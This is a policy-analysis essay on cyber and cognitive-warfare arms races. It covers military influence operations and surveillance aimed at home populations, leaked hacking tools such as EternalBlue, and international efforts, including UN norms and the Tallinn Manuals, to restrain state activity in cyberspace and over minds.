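Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, looked for arms races between the United States and Iran and between the two Koreas. They counted a rivalry as an arms race only if both sides were building up unusually fast and there was evidence that each was reacting to the other. Researchers on conventional arms often call a build-up rapid if spending or troop numbers grow by at least 8 percent a year for three consecutive years. Comparable figures for cyber weapons do not exist, so Craig and Valeriano used budgets, staff numbers and other indirect measures.

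Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total American defense spending fell. The Department of Homeland Security's cyber division grew by 134 percent between 2009 and 2014. Iran's published cybersecurity budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

The sequence of events is better evidence than the budgets that the United States and Iran were reacting to each other. The United States launched six of the seven recorded incidents between them from 2001 to 2011. After the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian plant, Iran's leader created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. In August 2012 the Shamoon attack, which Craig and Valeriano attribute to Iran, disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In January 2013 the American general William Shelton said publicly that Stuxnet had "generated a reaction", called for more cyber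 spending and announced plans to add 1,000 people.

Even so, these figures are weak evidence for an arms race. The Iranian series starts three years after Stuxnet was discovered, so we can't tell from it whether Stuxnet changed anything. Cyber Command started from almost nothing, and its budget more than doubled in 2014 as it built the Cyber Mission Force. Its 2014 budget was more than 20 times Iran's in 2015. Craig and Valeriano accept that Russia or China may have driven American spending as much as Iran did, and do not claim to have shown a causal link.

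The Korean case has a clearer trigger but weaker incident data. Ten of the eleven recorded incidents up to 2011 came from the North. In 2009 an attack hit South Korean government and bank websites. The next year Seoul created a cyber command, and the defense ministry gave the North Korean threat as the reason. After a 2013 attack shut down banks and television stations, South Korea announced that it would train another 5,000 cyber troops.

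The estimate that North Korea's hacker force grew twelvefold after 2009 comes from defectors and South Korean news reports, and both had reasons to exaggerate. The measure used for South Korea is the number of encrypted web servers per million people, which rose from 14 in 2003 to 2,178 in 2014. Online shops and banks also use such servers, so the increase is weak evidence of military growth.

Other researchers doubt that "race" is the right word. Pernik (2018), in *Preparing for Cyber Conflict*, describes the growth of military cyber forces as incremental and spread over several decades, despite the media hype. Craig points out that countries adopted military cyber units faster than they had adopted battleships, aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. But opening an office is much cheaper than building a carrier, and Smeets argues that people underestimate the time and resources an effective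 cyber command takes. *The Cyber Arms Watch* separately rates the offensive capabilities that 60 states declare and those that outsiders believe they have. A rival has to react to what it believes a state has, which may differ widely from what the state declares.

### Each side's account of the other's cognitive warfare

The Xinhua Institute, a think tank belonging to China's state news agency, released a report called *Colonization of the Mind* at a media forum in Kunming on September 7, 2025. According to Xinhua (2025), the institute accused the United States of escalating cognitive warfare out of "hegemonic anxiety" and of using AI to shape how the world sees things. It also claimed that the 2022 US National Security Strategy had put cognitive warfare on a par with physical combat and made the cognitive domain fully independent. In 2025, however, US senators were still asking the Pentagon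 to define cognitive warfare.

American writers make a similar claim about China. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, published by the US Marine Corps University's press, states that the Chinese Communist Party now recognizes the cognitive realm as "a unique domain of warfare" and has an unprecedented ability to shape it. This claim is better supported than Xinhua's, because Chinese officers do write about the cognitive domain, though not necessarily in binding doctrine. NATO and American advocates of a cognitive domain rely on similar Chinese and Russian writings, so officials on each side can believe that the other has already taken the step they are considering.

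The two sides also read each other's accusations. David Maxwell, a retired officer who wants the Pentagon to appoint a lead office for cognitive warfare, reproduced Xinhua's article on the report in Small Wars Journal. The institute later reissued the report as a book in Chinese and English, along with another on American military power, according to *Xinhua's think tank launches new book on U.S. mind colonization, military hegemony*.

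Xinhua's report is weak evidence of what the Chinese military intends. Xinhua's institute handed it out to forum participants, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative* interprets it as a step toward undermining American cultural influence worldwide. The report could itself count as cognitive warfare under NATO's broad definition, which includes coordinated non-military activities.

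Some of China's accusations against the United States have a factual basis. The secret American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines gave Beijing a real case to cite, as Stuxnet did for Iran. Iran could count its broken centrifuges, but the vaccine campaign's effects are harder to measure. Officials who react to quotations from the other side's journals see only the passages that an analyst chose to translate.

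In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, saying they supported military uses including "purported brain-control weaponry". The notice did not describe any weapon. Research on connecting brains to computers also helps paralyzed patients, so a foreign government would find it very hard to prove its laboratories had no military purpose.

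China's own reorganization gives less reason to fear a cognitive force. Its Strategic Support Force, created at the end of 2015, combined space, cyber and electronic warfare with a psychological warfare unit, Base 311. In April 2024 Beijing replaced the Strategic Support Force with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force, and an Information Support Force that runs the military's networks. Base 311 probably went to the Cyberspace Force.

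China was hardly imitating the United States, which still has no separate cyber service, although separating space from cyber brings China closer to the American arrangement. More importantly, China, whose officers write most freely about the cognitive domain, could have given it an organization of its own but did not. Germany also placed its psychological operations center in its Cyber and Information Domain Service. Both cases suggest that influence units are more likely to end up inside cyber forces than in separate organizations.

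### Can anyone tell defense from offense?

A government can usually protect its own people's minds without trying to influence foreign audiences. It can teach soldiers to recognize forged orders, for example, or publish corrections. Nobody would reasonably mistake a media literacy course for preparation to attack, so the security dilemma should be milder for minds than for networks, as long as governments keep to this kind of work.

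Research is harder to classify as defensive or offensive. An army can use a study of how contradictory reports paralyze a headquarters both to protect its own staff and to confuse an enemy's. Testing whether people can resist an AI propagandist requires building one. NATO's scientists call their mostly unpublished studies defensive, but a Chinese officer would trust that label no more than an American officer would trust it in Chinese regulations.

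Outsiders could judge a program by how it operates, not by what officials call it. A unit that only trains its own side doesn't need fake accounts, foreign-language personas or contractors who hide the origin of messages. A military that buys those things is preparing to influence other people. Governments could disclose some of this information without giving away much, but the purchases that would reveal a program's purpose are usually secret.

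Even full disclosure might not help, because governments disagree about what an attack is. In NATO CCDCOE's 2021 conference volume, Nikola Pijović contrasts the United States and its closest intelligence partners, which focus on securing networks, with Russia and China, which focus on securing the information those networks carry. The first group would see an accurate broadcast about corruption in Beijing, sent under the sender's own name, as legitimate speech, while the second would see it as a threat. So the messages that NATO's advocates consider most defensible, truthful ones sent under the alliance's own name, could alarm China even if its leaders believed everything NATO said about its intentions.

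## Effects on the home population

Military cyber and influence work has affected the people it was supposed to protect. Hackers used a stolen American spying tool against hospitals, army units looking for disinformation read their own citizens' posts, and South Korean soldiers secretly promoted the governing party online. Reporters, courts and inquiries ended much of this, though often too late to prevent the harm. Cognitive warfare could make such cases more common, because a military that defends its citizens' minds has a reason to find out what they think.

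### Tools that escape

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of stolen NSA hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on another computer without anyone there opening a file. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department and whose director also ran Cyber Command, had used the tool for more than five years, former officials told The Washington Post. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it when the tool became public.

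On May 12 a program called WannaCry, which the American and British governments later blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and demanded a ransom. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The damage would probably have been much worse if a security researcher had not registered a web address he found in the code, which turned out to switch the program off.

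Six weeks later, Russian military intelligence hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. NotPetya combined EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit with a tool that collected passwords from computers' memory, so it could also reach machines with the Microsoft fix. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. American prosecutors calculated that three victims alone, including a Pennsylvania hospital group, had lost nearly $1 billion.

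The NSA did not launch either attack, and organizations that installed the fix promptly were safe from WannaCry. But for years the agency had known of a flaw in computers that American hospitals used, and had relied on keeping it secret to protect them. Calling cyberspace a warfighting domain probably made little difference, since the NSA would have collected such flaws for spying anyway, though standing offensive operations do increase demand for them.

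The government already had a procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but it had published few details before the White House released the charter in November 2017. Officials from the NSA, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce weigh a flaw's value for spying or attack against the harm if someone else finds it. The charter favors disclosure, but secrecy agreements with private sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process. Congress later required annual figures. The first to be made public, in early 2025, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. They leave out how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become more open.

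Hacking tools still leak. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defense contractor, pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight parts of hacking tools that the contractor had intended only for the US government and close allies.

In influence work, the tool most likely to leak would be an AI model that a military had trained to persuade. An employee could copy it as easily as Williams copied code, and a model that persuades English speakers abroad would also persuade them at home. The leak would probably matter less than EternalBlue's did, because Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that a small, freely available model can be made about as persuasive as a much larger one, and a thief would still have to find an audience.

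Influence units may face a similar disclosure question. If military researchers find a way to hide fake accounts from a platform's detection systems, they can report it or keep it for their own use. If they keep it, anyone else who finds the same method can use it on Americans. The charter deals with flaws in software and hardware, so it is unlikely to cover such a discovery.

### Watching citizens in order to defend them

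Snowden's first documents, published in June 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of almost every phone call in the United States. The records included numbers, times and durations but not what people said. Officials wanted to find foreign terrorists' contacts inside the country, and because they could not know in advance whose records would matter, they collected nearly everyone's. Another program gathered foreigners' messages from American technology companies, including those they had exchanged with Americans.

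The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the phone program in 2014 and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled the program unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection the next month. Congress renewed the program aimed at foreigners' messages in 2018 and 2024. The FBI used data from that program, which another agency had collected to watch foreigners, to look up Americans. A court opinion declassified in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of such data, some of them for people arrested at racial justice protests.

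The British Army formed its 77th Brigade in 2015 to influence foreign audiences and counter hostile messages. In April 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, said the brigade was helping to quash rumors about the pandemic. The government maintained that the brigade did not target the British public. But a former member told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that soldiers had monitored the posts of ordinary, frightened people. By this account, the unit got around the legal problem of monitoring people in Britain by assuming that any profile without a real name and nationality might belong to a foreign agent.

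The defense ministry denied monitoring individuals and said that the brigade studied trends. One anonymous witness can't establish how widespread the practice was. The reasoning is believable, though, because an analyst often can't tell from a profile where its owner lives. A rule that protects only citizens does little for them if analysts may presume that a stranger is foreign.

The Dutch case is much better documented. In March 2020 the Dutch army set up a Land Information Manoeuvre Centre to collect information about the pandemic. NL Times' *Defense secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020) summarized an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that soldiers had spent months watching groups such as Viruswaarheid, which opposed the government's pandemic measures, and the Yellow Vests. They also followed an alternative news site and mapped pickup points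 for the newspaper *De Andere Krant*. The army shared its reports with the police and the national counterterrorism coordinator.

In January 2023 an independent committee, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, published its findings in *Grondslag gezocht* ("legal basis sought"). The center had produced 87 reports, at first about pressure on hospitals and later about disinformation. The committee concluded that this work had no legal basis, and would have had none even if the soldiers had handled no personal data. The armed forces had in effect deployed themselves inside their own country for eight months.

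The committee judged the surveillance less harshly than the press did. It considered the processing of personal data limited in scale and found no sign that soldiers had searched for particular people or kept profiles. Most of the processing took place inside a media-monitoring tool that gave analysts only summaries, although some reports included individuals' political opinions taken from news articles. The center had not intended to process personal data, but the software had to process what people had written to summarize it.

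The committee traced the center partly to doctrine. The army had wanted to try "information-driven operations" for some time, and its leaders saw the pandemic as an opportunity to start. Commanders labeled the center an experiment without assessing the legal risks, and did not take their lawyers' warnings seriously enough. Defense Minister Kajsa Ollongren accepted the conclusions in a letter to parliament and called the army's self-deployment fundamentally wrong (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2023).

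This is the closest precedent for cognitive warfare. The army had a concept and cheap software, and during a crisis it went ahead while officials were still looking for a law that would allow it.

### Influence turned inward

South Korea's Cyber Command interfered in its own country's politics. From 2011 to 2013, its members wrote and spread more than 9,000 political comments online, according to *Ex-defense minister gets commuted 2-year sentence for political meddling* (Son, 2023). The comments supported the conservative government and criticized the opposition, and the command passed them off as cyber warfare against North Korea. The conservatives won the general election of April 2012 and the presidential election that December.

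The Asia Business Daily reported that the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for Yeon Je-wook, a former head of the command. The case against Kim Kwan-jin, the defense minister at the time, took longer. A court sentenced Kim to two and a half years in 2019, and an appeals court reduced the sentence by two months in 2020. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2022 over a related charge of abusing power. In August 2023 the appeals court sentenced Kim to two years but did not jail him immediately.

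Kim was by then advising the next conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, on defense innovation. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Kim was among about 450,000 people due for a Lunar New Year pardon. Kim had dropped a further appeal shortly before, raising suspicions that someone had promised the pardon in advance, according to *President Yoon repeatedly abuses his pardon power*.

The comments probably didn't decide the presidential election, since there were only nine thousand of them over about two years and Park Geun-hye won by about a million votes. The more serious harm was that soldiers under orders took sides in an election.

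The government did not need a cyber force for this, and the cyber mission was useful mainly as an excuse. The civilian intelligence service and the Defense Security Command, which handled military counterintelligence, ran similar efforts. In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two former presidential aides who had used the command's staff (Lee, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff*). The staff posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter and published web magazines that appeared to come from private groups.

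In the *2018 Defense White Paper*, South Korea's defense ministry announced that it had abolished Cyber Command's "politically controversial psychological warfare function". Abolishing it was a stronger remedy than promising to use it properly, because outsiders can check whether a unit exists more easily than they can check what it writes.

South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command kept its surveillance role through repeated reforms and name changes. Its former commander is on trial for allegedly sending troops to arrest opposition lawmakers when Yoon declared martial law in December 2024. A lawmaker accused the command of reviving civilian surveillance that earlier reforms had ended (Asia News Network, *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years*). In July 2026 the cabinet approved decrees to break up the command and end the military's power to watch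 people and collect personal information about them (The Korea Times, *Cabinet approves decrees to reform military counterintelligence unit*, 2026).

In April 2020, the headquarters running the Canadian military's pandemic response proposed information operations within Canada, using methods similar to those from the war in Afghanistan. The planners wanted to prevent civil disobedience and reinforce the government's health messages, and they did not think they needed ministers' approval. The chief of the defense staff stopped the plan within weeks. A retired general who investigated found that some officers had seen the pandemic as a chance to make information operations routine. Separately, military intelligence officers collected information about Black Lives Matter organizers in Ontario, arguing that the troops helping in care homes there needed it.

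The Israeli army has used fake accounts to influence its own public. Haaretz reported in 2023 that the military spokesperson's unit used them during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza to show Israelis images of air strikes, under a hashtag meaning "Gaza regrets". The army admitted this and called it a mistake. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, staff in the army's influence department, which is supposed to target foreign audiences, ran a Hebrew Telegram channel with graphic videos of dead Hamas fighters. The army first denied any connection to the channel, then admitted that its staff had run it without authorization.

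Most of these officers seem to have believed they were supporting the war effort or public health. Such cases are hard to prevent with rules against partisan messages alone, because an officer who wants to raise morale or calm people down may not see the work as propaganda.

### What American law forbids

Congress has forbidden the Pentagon to spend money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless a law specifically allows it. Covert action may not aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media, and since 2022 a similar ban has applied to the military's clandestine influence operations. The better-known Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 covers the State Department and government broadcasters such as Voice of America, but not the Pentagon. Since 2013 it has allowed the department and the broadcasters to give Americans their programs on request.

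The spending ban does not define propaganda, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets such bans as covering self-praise, purely partisan material and messages that hide the government's role. In 2008 The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had given private briefings and trips to retired officers who appeared on television as independent analysts of the Iraq war. The auditors concluded the next year that this had not broken the ban, partly because they found no evidence that the Pentagon had paid for favorable comments. So the Pentagon can still do a lot to influence Americans through people willing to repeat its arguments.

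The law also depends on a line between foreign and domestic audiences that messages cross easily. In a 2003 plan for information operations, the Pentagon acknowledged that Americans increasingly consumed messages meant for foreigners. It said the distinction between the two audiences increasingly depended on what the government intended rather than where its messages went. The secret campaign in the Philippines against Chinese vaccines used Tagalog, which well over a million people speak at home in the United States, and its posts could easily have reached them.

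Chatbots make these rules even harder to apply. A lawyer can read a leaflet before anyone prints it, but a chatbot writes a new text for each person, so there is nothing complete to review in advance. A broadcaster can choose the countries it transmits to, but a chatbot's user may be an American writing in Arabic, or may be using software that hides their location. The surest way to exclude Americans would be to identify each user, which would mean collecting personal data from the people the law is meant to protect.

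Material published abroad can also reach the home population through AI systems that search the web or train on it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites about a third of the time. Academic researchers ran a different test later that year and found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly on obscure questions with few other sources. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was already spreading, so its figure probably overstates what ordinary users see. An American operation that filled foreign websites with invented stories would carry the same risk, and a ban based on intent would not cover it.

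In 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI's foreign influence task force and the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, arguing that such work had led to censorship of Americans. Both were civilian bodies that might have responded to a foreign influence campaign. If a serious one occurs, the president may have few options outside the military.

### Does exposure work?

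Defenders of military information work can reply that in most of these cases democratic institutions corrected the abuse. Reporters, judges and parliaments can find abuses and stop them, a protection that people in authoritarian states usually lack.

| Activity | Began | Became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American phone records** | 2001 | 2013, in full | A former contractor's leak |
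| **South Korean Cyber Command's comments** | 2011 | 2013 | Press and lawmakers |
| **Dutch army center** | March 2020 | November 2020 | Newspaper investigation |
| **Canadian pandemic plan** | April 2020 | July 2020 | Press, after the military had stopped it |
| **British monitoring, as alleged** | 2020 | January 2023 | A former soldier and a campaign group |
| **Israeli Telegram channel** | October 2023 | December 2023 | Newspaper investigation |

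Two cases strongly support the reply. The Dutch minister halted the center's work 12 days after NRC's article, and the chain of command stopped the Canadian plan. But regular legislative oversight helped expose only the South Korean case, and only after both elections were over. Most of the others came to light because of a leak or a persistent reporter.

The record also includes only cases that became public, so the number that stayed secret is unknown. Influence work may be especially hard to detect because a successful fake account appears to belong to an ordinary citizen. The American phone program left court orders and contracts with companies, while a unit posting comments may leave little evidence that outsiders would recognize.

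Punishment has been light or late. South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on the presidential aides about 13 years after their operation ended, and a pardon cut short the former defense minister's punishment. Officers considering a similar order would have much less reason to fear prison than embarrassment.

### Citizens as the thing defended

Cognitive resilience is people's ability to keep making sound decisions while someone tries to manipulate them. The NATO Chief Scientist's report identifies targets ranging from an individual's attitudes to a society's democratic values, and calls for all of government and society to respond. Two current NATO research projects deal with warning signs of cognitive warfare in cyberspace and with tools from monitoring to AI-based automation. No public information indicates that either project uses citizens' data, but most of the research is secret.

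Defending a network requires knowing its condition, so administrators scan their machines for missing updates. A government defending its population's minds would likewise need to know what people believe and whom they trust. In a June 2026 review for the European Student Think Tank, Perrone asks governments for measurable indicators of social resilience. Anonymous surveys could supply them without much intrusion.

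Spotting an attack while it is under way is more intrusive. Perrone points out that hostile operations often look like normal public debate, so an analyst searching for foreign material has to read domestic material too. False alarms are also a problem, as in any search for something rare. In an invented example, a country has 10 million social media accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to a foreign service, and software detects 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 foreign accounts and almost 100,000 genuine ones, so more than 99 percent of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

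AI has removed much of the cost that once limited this kind of reading. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT classified posts by topic or viewpoint more accurately than paid online workers, at a rate of under $3,000 per million posts. Models have become much cheaper since. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out certain uses of AI, including mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute is still in court.

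Supporters of cognitive resilience don't propose to police opinion. Perrone writes that cognitive superiority should not mean "thought control" and that governments must not restrict domestic debate. The recommended measures, such as media literacy, open institutions and standards for authenticating video, are mostly harmless to privacy. NATO's scientists base their model on legal and ethical frameworks and plan to study them further. These commitments appear sincere, but the Dutch army also worked in a country with strong privacy law, and its lawyers objected.

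The Netherlands is now trying to write more specific safeguards. A bill on military readiness would give the armed forces a legal basis for handling personal data while they train and prepare. It would forbid soldiers to monitor people systematically through public sources, with an exception for gathering information about specific people. *Ontwerp Besluit gegevensverwerking Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), a draft decree published for comment in July, would require the defense minister to name the area, the categories of people, the purpose and the unit in each order. Orders would last up to a year and could be renewed. In an emergency, a commander could start without the minister's approval but would have to request it immediately.

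The decree would also require electronic logs of who looked at the data and make the human user responsible for what an AI system produces. These rules address several failures of 2020. Their main weakness is that the defense minister gives the permission, so no judge or outside body would have to agree beforehand. In its advice, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2026) observed that the bill would create new powers, and called for good supervision and a limit on how long the military may keep data. The bill now sets that limit at two years, with up to two two-year extensions.

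Supervision is already difficult. NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026) reported that the civilian and military intelligence services did not always follow the law when handling large databases, and that some employees had unauthorized access. *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that two months later the watchdogs objected to plans that would let both services collect data on anyone they considered a threat without prior permission. The committee that investigated the army center had warned against creating a third intelligence service, which a military with its own monitoring powers could gradually become.

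A narrower definition would avoid much of this. *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (Davitch, 2026), an article in the Pentagon's Joint Force Quarterly, defines defensive cognitive warfare as protecting friendly forces from attempts to distort their perception, disorient their judgment and degrade their decisions. Davitch, an Air Force colonel, wants troops to learn techniques such as looking for evidence against their own beliefs, and to take part in exercises in which a red team feeds them forged orders and faked radio messages. Evaluators would check whether analysts recognized the false information and whether the commander still gave the right order at the right time.

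Under this approach, the military would test performance on a task with a known answer, so it would not need to know anyone's political views or collect civilians' posts. But it would leave the public's defense to schools, election officials and the press, and a government that thought them too weak might extend the military's mission after the first serious attack.

Protecting troops can still become a reason to watch civilians. The Canadian officers who gathered information on Black Lives Matter organizers said they were doing it for a military mission. Soldiers are also citizens, and Davitch counts dissension in the ranks among the harms of foreign disinformation. A commander who had to report a unit's cognitive readiness every quarter, as the article proposes, might treat a soldier's doubts about a war as a sign of enemy influence. The definition would be safer with an explicit rule that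 the military may test how its people handle false information but may not record their political opinions or collect civilians' posts for the tests.

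## Attempts at restraint and what they suggest for minds

Agreements between governments could in theory restrain more states than domestic law, which binds one government at a time. Diplomats have discussed rules for state activity in computer networks since 1998, when Russia took the subject to the UN General Assembly. They have produced a list of voluntary norms and a permanent forum for further talks. The United States and China made a separate deal, which seems to have held for a year or two. International law on influence dates back to radio broadcasting in the 1930s, but it permits most propaganda.

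### Eleven voluntary norms

In June 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes them as "voluntary, non-binding". Several are about cooperation, such as helping a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Under two others, a state should not intentionally damage infrastructure that serves the public, and it should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks. The United States had pushed for both, according to the Council on Foreign Relations comment *The 2015 GGE Report*.

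The infrastructure norm bars a state only from activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that the norms do not prohibit anything the law otherwise allows. A military that considered a power station a lawful target in wartime could therefore attack it without breaking the norm.

On December 23, 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A Russian expert had agreed to the norms six months earlier. Moscow denied any role, so it never had to reconcile the attack with those norms. The European Union and the United States took almost five years to impose sanctions or bring charges against Russian military intelligence over the blackout.

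Defenders of the norms can reply that people break laws too, and that an agreed text makes it easier for governments to condemn an attack together. But joint condemnation helps only after the attack, and only if governments are willing to name the attacker.

### The agreement on commercial spying

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets over networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. It would not have forbidden the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, which American officials had disclosed earlier that year and blamed on China.

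In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, and most of it came before the agreement. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, lists other possible causes, including American charges against five Chinese officers, the threat of sanctions, and a reorganization of the Chinese military. Chinese hackers were also becoming more skilled, so some of the apparent fall may be due to undetected intrusions.

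The lull was short. HCSS links the later rise in Chinese spying to worsening relations after Donald Trump's election. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from dozens of technology companies for Chinese state security.

Even so, this is the best evidence that an agreement changed what states did in cyberspace, if only by adding to the pressure on Beijing. It banned one kind of theft, and Washington had sanctions ready. The victims were companies that paid investigators to look for intruders, so outsiders could roughly count violations. They could not count violations of an agreement on influence the same way, because the people targeted seldom know it and rarely hire anyone to find out.

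The agreement also required the United States to change very little, since Washington said it did not steal secrets for its companies. A ban on covert influence would require it to give up something its military does.

### The Tallinn Manuals

Legal scholars tried another approach, working out what existing law required. NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, Estonia, invited a group of them, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, to write the *Tallinn Manual*. The 2013 edition dealt mainly with war. The 2017 edition, which has 154 rules, added peacetime operations. Neither edition binds any government, and NATO has not adopted either as policy.

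The experts judged cyber operations mainly by their effects, so an operation that destroys equipment can count as a use of force, just as a bomb would. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was an "armed attack" that would have entitled Iran to respond in self-defense.

In 2018 the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven major cyber operations and found little sign that governments relied on the manual's rules. States often preferred to keep their legal position vague, which leaves them free to choose their response and to conduct similar operations themselves later. The manuals have still been useful to military lawyers, who need a text to consult when a commander asks whether an operation is legal.

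The manuals' focus on effects makes them much less useful for dealing with influence campaigns. The experts distinguished coercion from persuasion and propaganda, and a campaign can change a million opinions without destroying any equipment.

### Habit and self-interest

Some political scientists think states have restrained themselves in cyberspace, but not mainly because of written rules. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that most operations did little damage. They argued that governments hold back because malicious code can spread to civilians or back to its authors, and because an enemy can copy a weapon once someone has used it.

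Decisions that governments made before any norms existed support this view. In 2003, according to The New York Times, American planners prepared to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts with a cyberattack, but officials feared the damage would spread through the world's financial system and never approved it. In 2011 officials considered disabling Libyan air defenses with a cyberattack and decided against it, partly because they did not want to set a precedent for Russia or China. The second case suggests that a government can want rules out of self-interest.

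The theory has limits. The count covers only operations that became public, and it ends in 2011. HCSS found that reported attacks and spying both rose between 2008 and 2018. Russia released the NotPetya malware in 2017 even though it was likely to spread beyond Ukraine, and it reached the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Self-interest gives states much less reason to hold back from influence operations. A false story can't shut down the sender's banks, and a unit that loses its fake accounts can cheaply make more. When the American campaign against Chinese vaccines became public, the Pentagon faced angry hearings in Manila but no retaliation on the scale it had feared over the Iraqi banks. Habit also weakens restraint, because governments broadcast to each other's populations throughout the Cold War and came to expect it.

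Embarrassment at home may be the exception. The Pentagon restricted messages aimed at whole populations after its own review. A democracy whose diplomats and health officials depend on foreign trust has more to lose from exposure than an authoritarian state, so any resulting restraint will probably be one-sided.

### A permanent forum at the UN

The next UN expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the General Assembly then ran two processes in parallel, one sponsored by the United States and one by Russia. They eventually merged into a working group open to all countries. The *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which members adopted by consensus that July, reaffirms the eleven norms of 2015 and leaves any new ones for later.

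They also agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, it holds a full session each year and a review conference every five years. ("ICT" stands for information and communications technologies.) Most countries oppose a binding treaty, while others think existing law has gaps that only a treaty can fill.

Assessments of the 2025 agreement differ. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) presents it as evidence that multilateral diplomacy can still succeed, though its publisher, the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, had supported the group. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls the outcome a major achievement but raises serious concerns about what members gave up to reach it. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving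 way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls the text "watered-down".

The Mechanism organized itself in March 2026 and held its first full session in New York from July 20 to 24. Members named disinformation among their main concerns, alongside ransomware and threats to undersea cables, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. But the two working groups meeting from December 7 to 11 deal with threats to critical infrastructure and with helping countries build basic defenses. Members have also argued over objections to some outside organizations taking part.

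The members are also divided over the law of war. Some governments want to clarify how it applies to cyber operations. Others refuse to discuss the question because they think doing so would mean accepting armed conflict in cyberspace and therefore militarizing it. The 2025 report does not mention the subject.

Diplomats would face the same choice with minds. A treaty on cognitive warfare would have to describe which operations are acceptable, and officers could cite that description as recognition of a legitimate military activity. But refusing to discuss the law of war has not kept armies out of cyberspace. Dozens of countries created cyber forces while diplomats argued, so silence does not look like a good way to prevent militarization.

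### Why influence is harder to limit

Russia and China have asked for international limits on harmful information for longer than most democracies have. In 2011 they and two Central Asian countries proposed a code of conduct for "information security", and six countries submitted a revised version in 2015. The 2011 draft would have committed governments to curbing information that undermined other countries' political and social stability or their cultural environment. Democracies read this as permission for censorship, since a government could claim that news reports about corruption or protests undermined its stability.

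The 2015 experts only "noted" the code, but a later UN working group text mentions it next to a 1965 General Assembly declaration against interfering in other countries' domestic affairs. Under the revised code, states would also have promised not to use networks to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election would have broken that promise.

Existing law restricts only some attempts to influence people's minds. States may lawfully send propaganda across borders in peacetime, and armies may lawfully deceive enemy forces. International law forbids intervention in matters that each state has the right to decide for itself, such as its choice of government. But in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful only if it uses coercion.

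In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation that manipulated another country's election results would clearly be unlawful intervention. Changing votes in a computer takes the decision away from the voters, but someone who votes after believing a lie has still made a free choice, at least in the legal sense, even if the persuasion does more to change the result.

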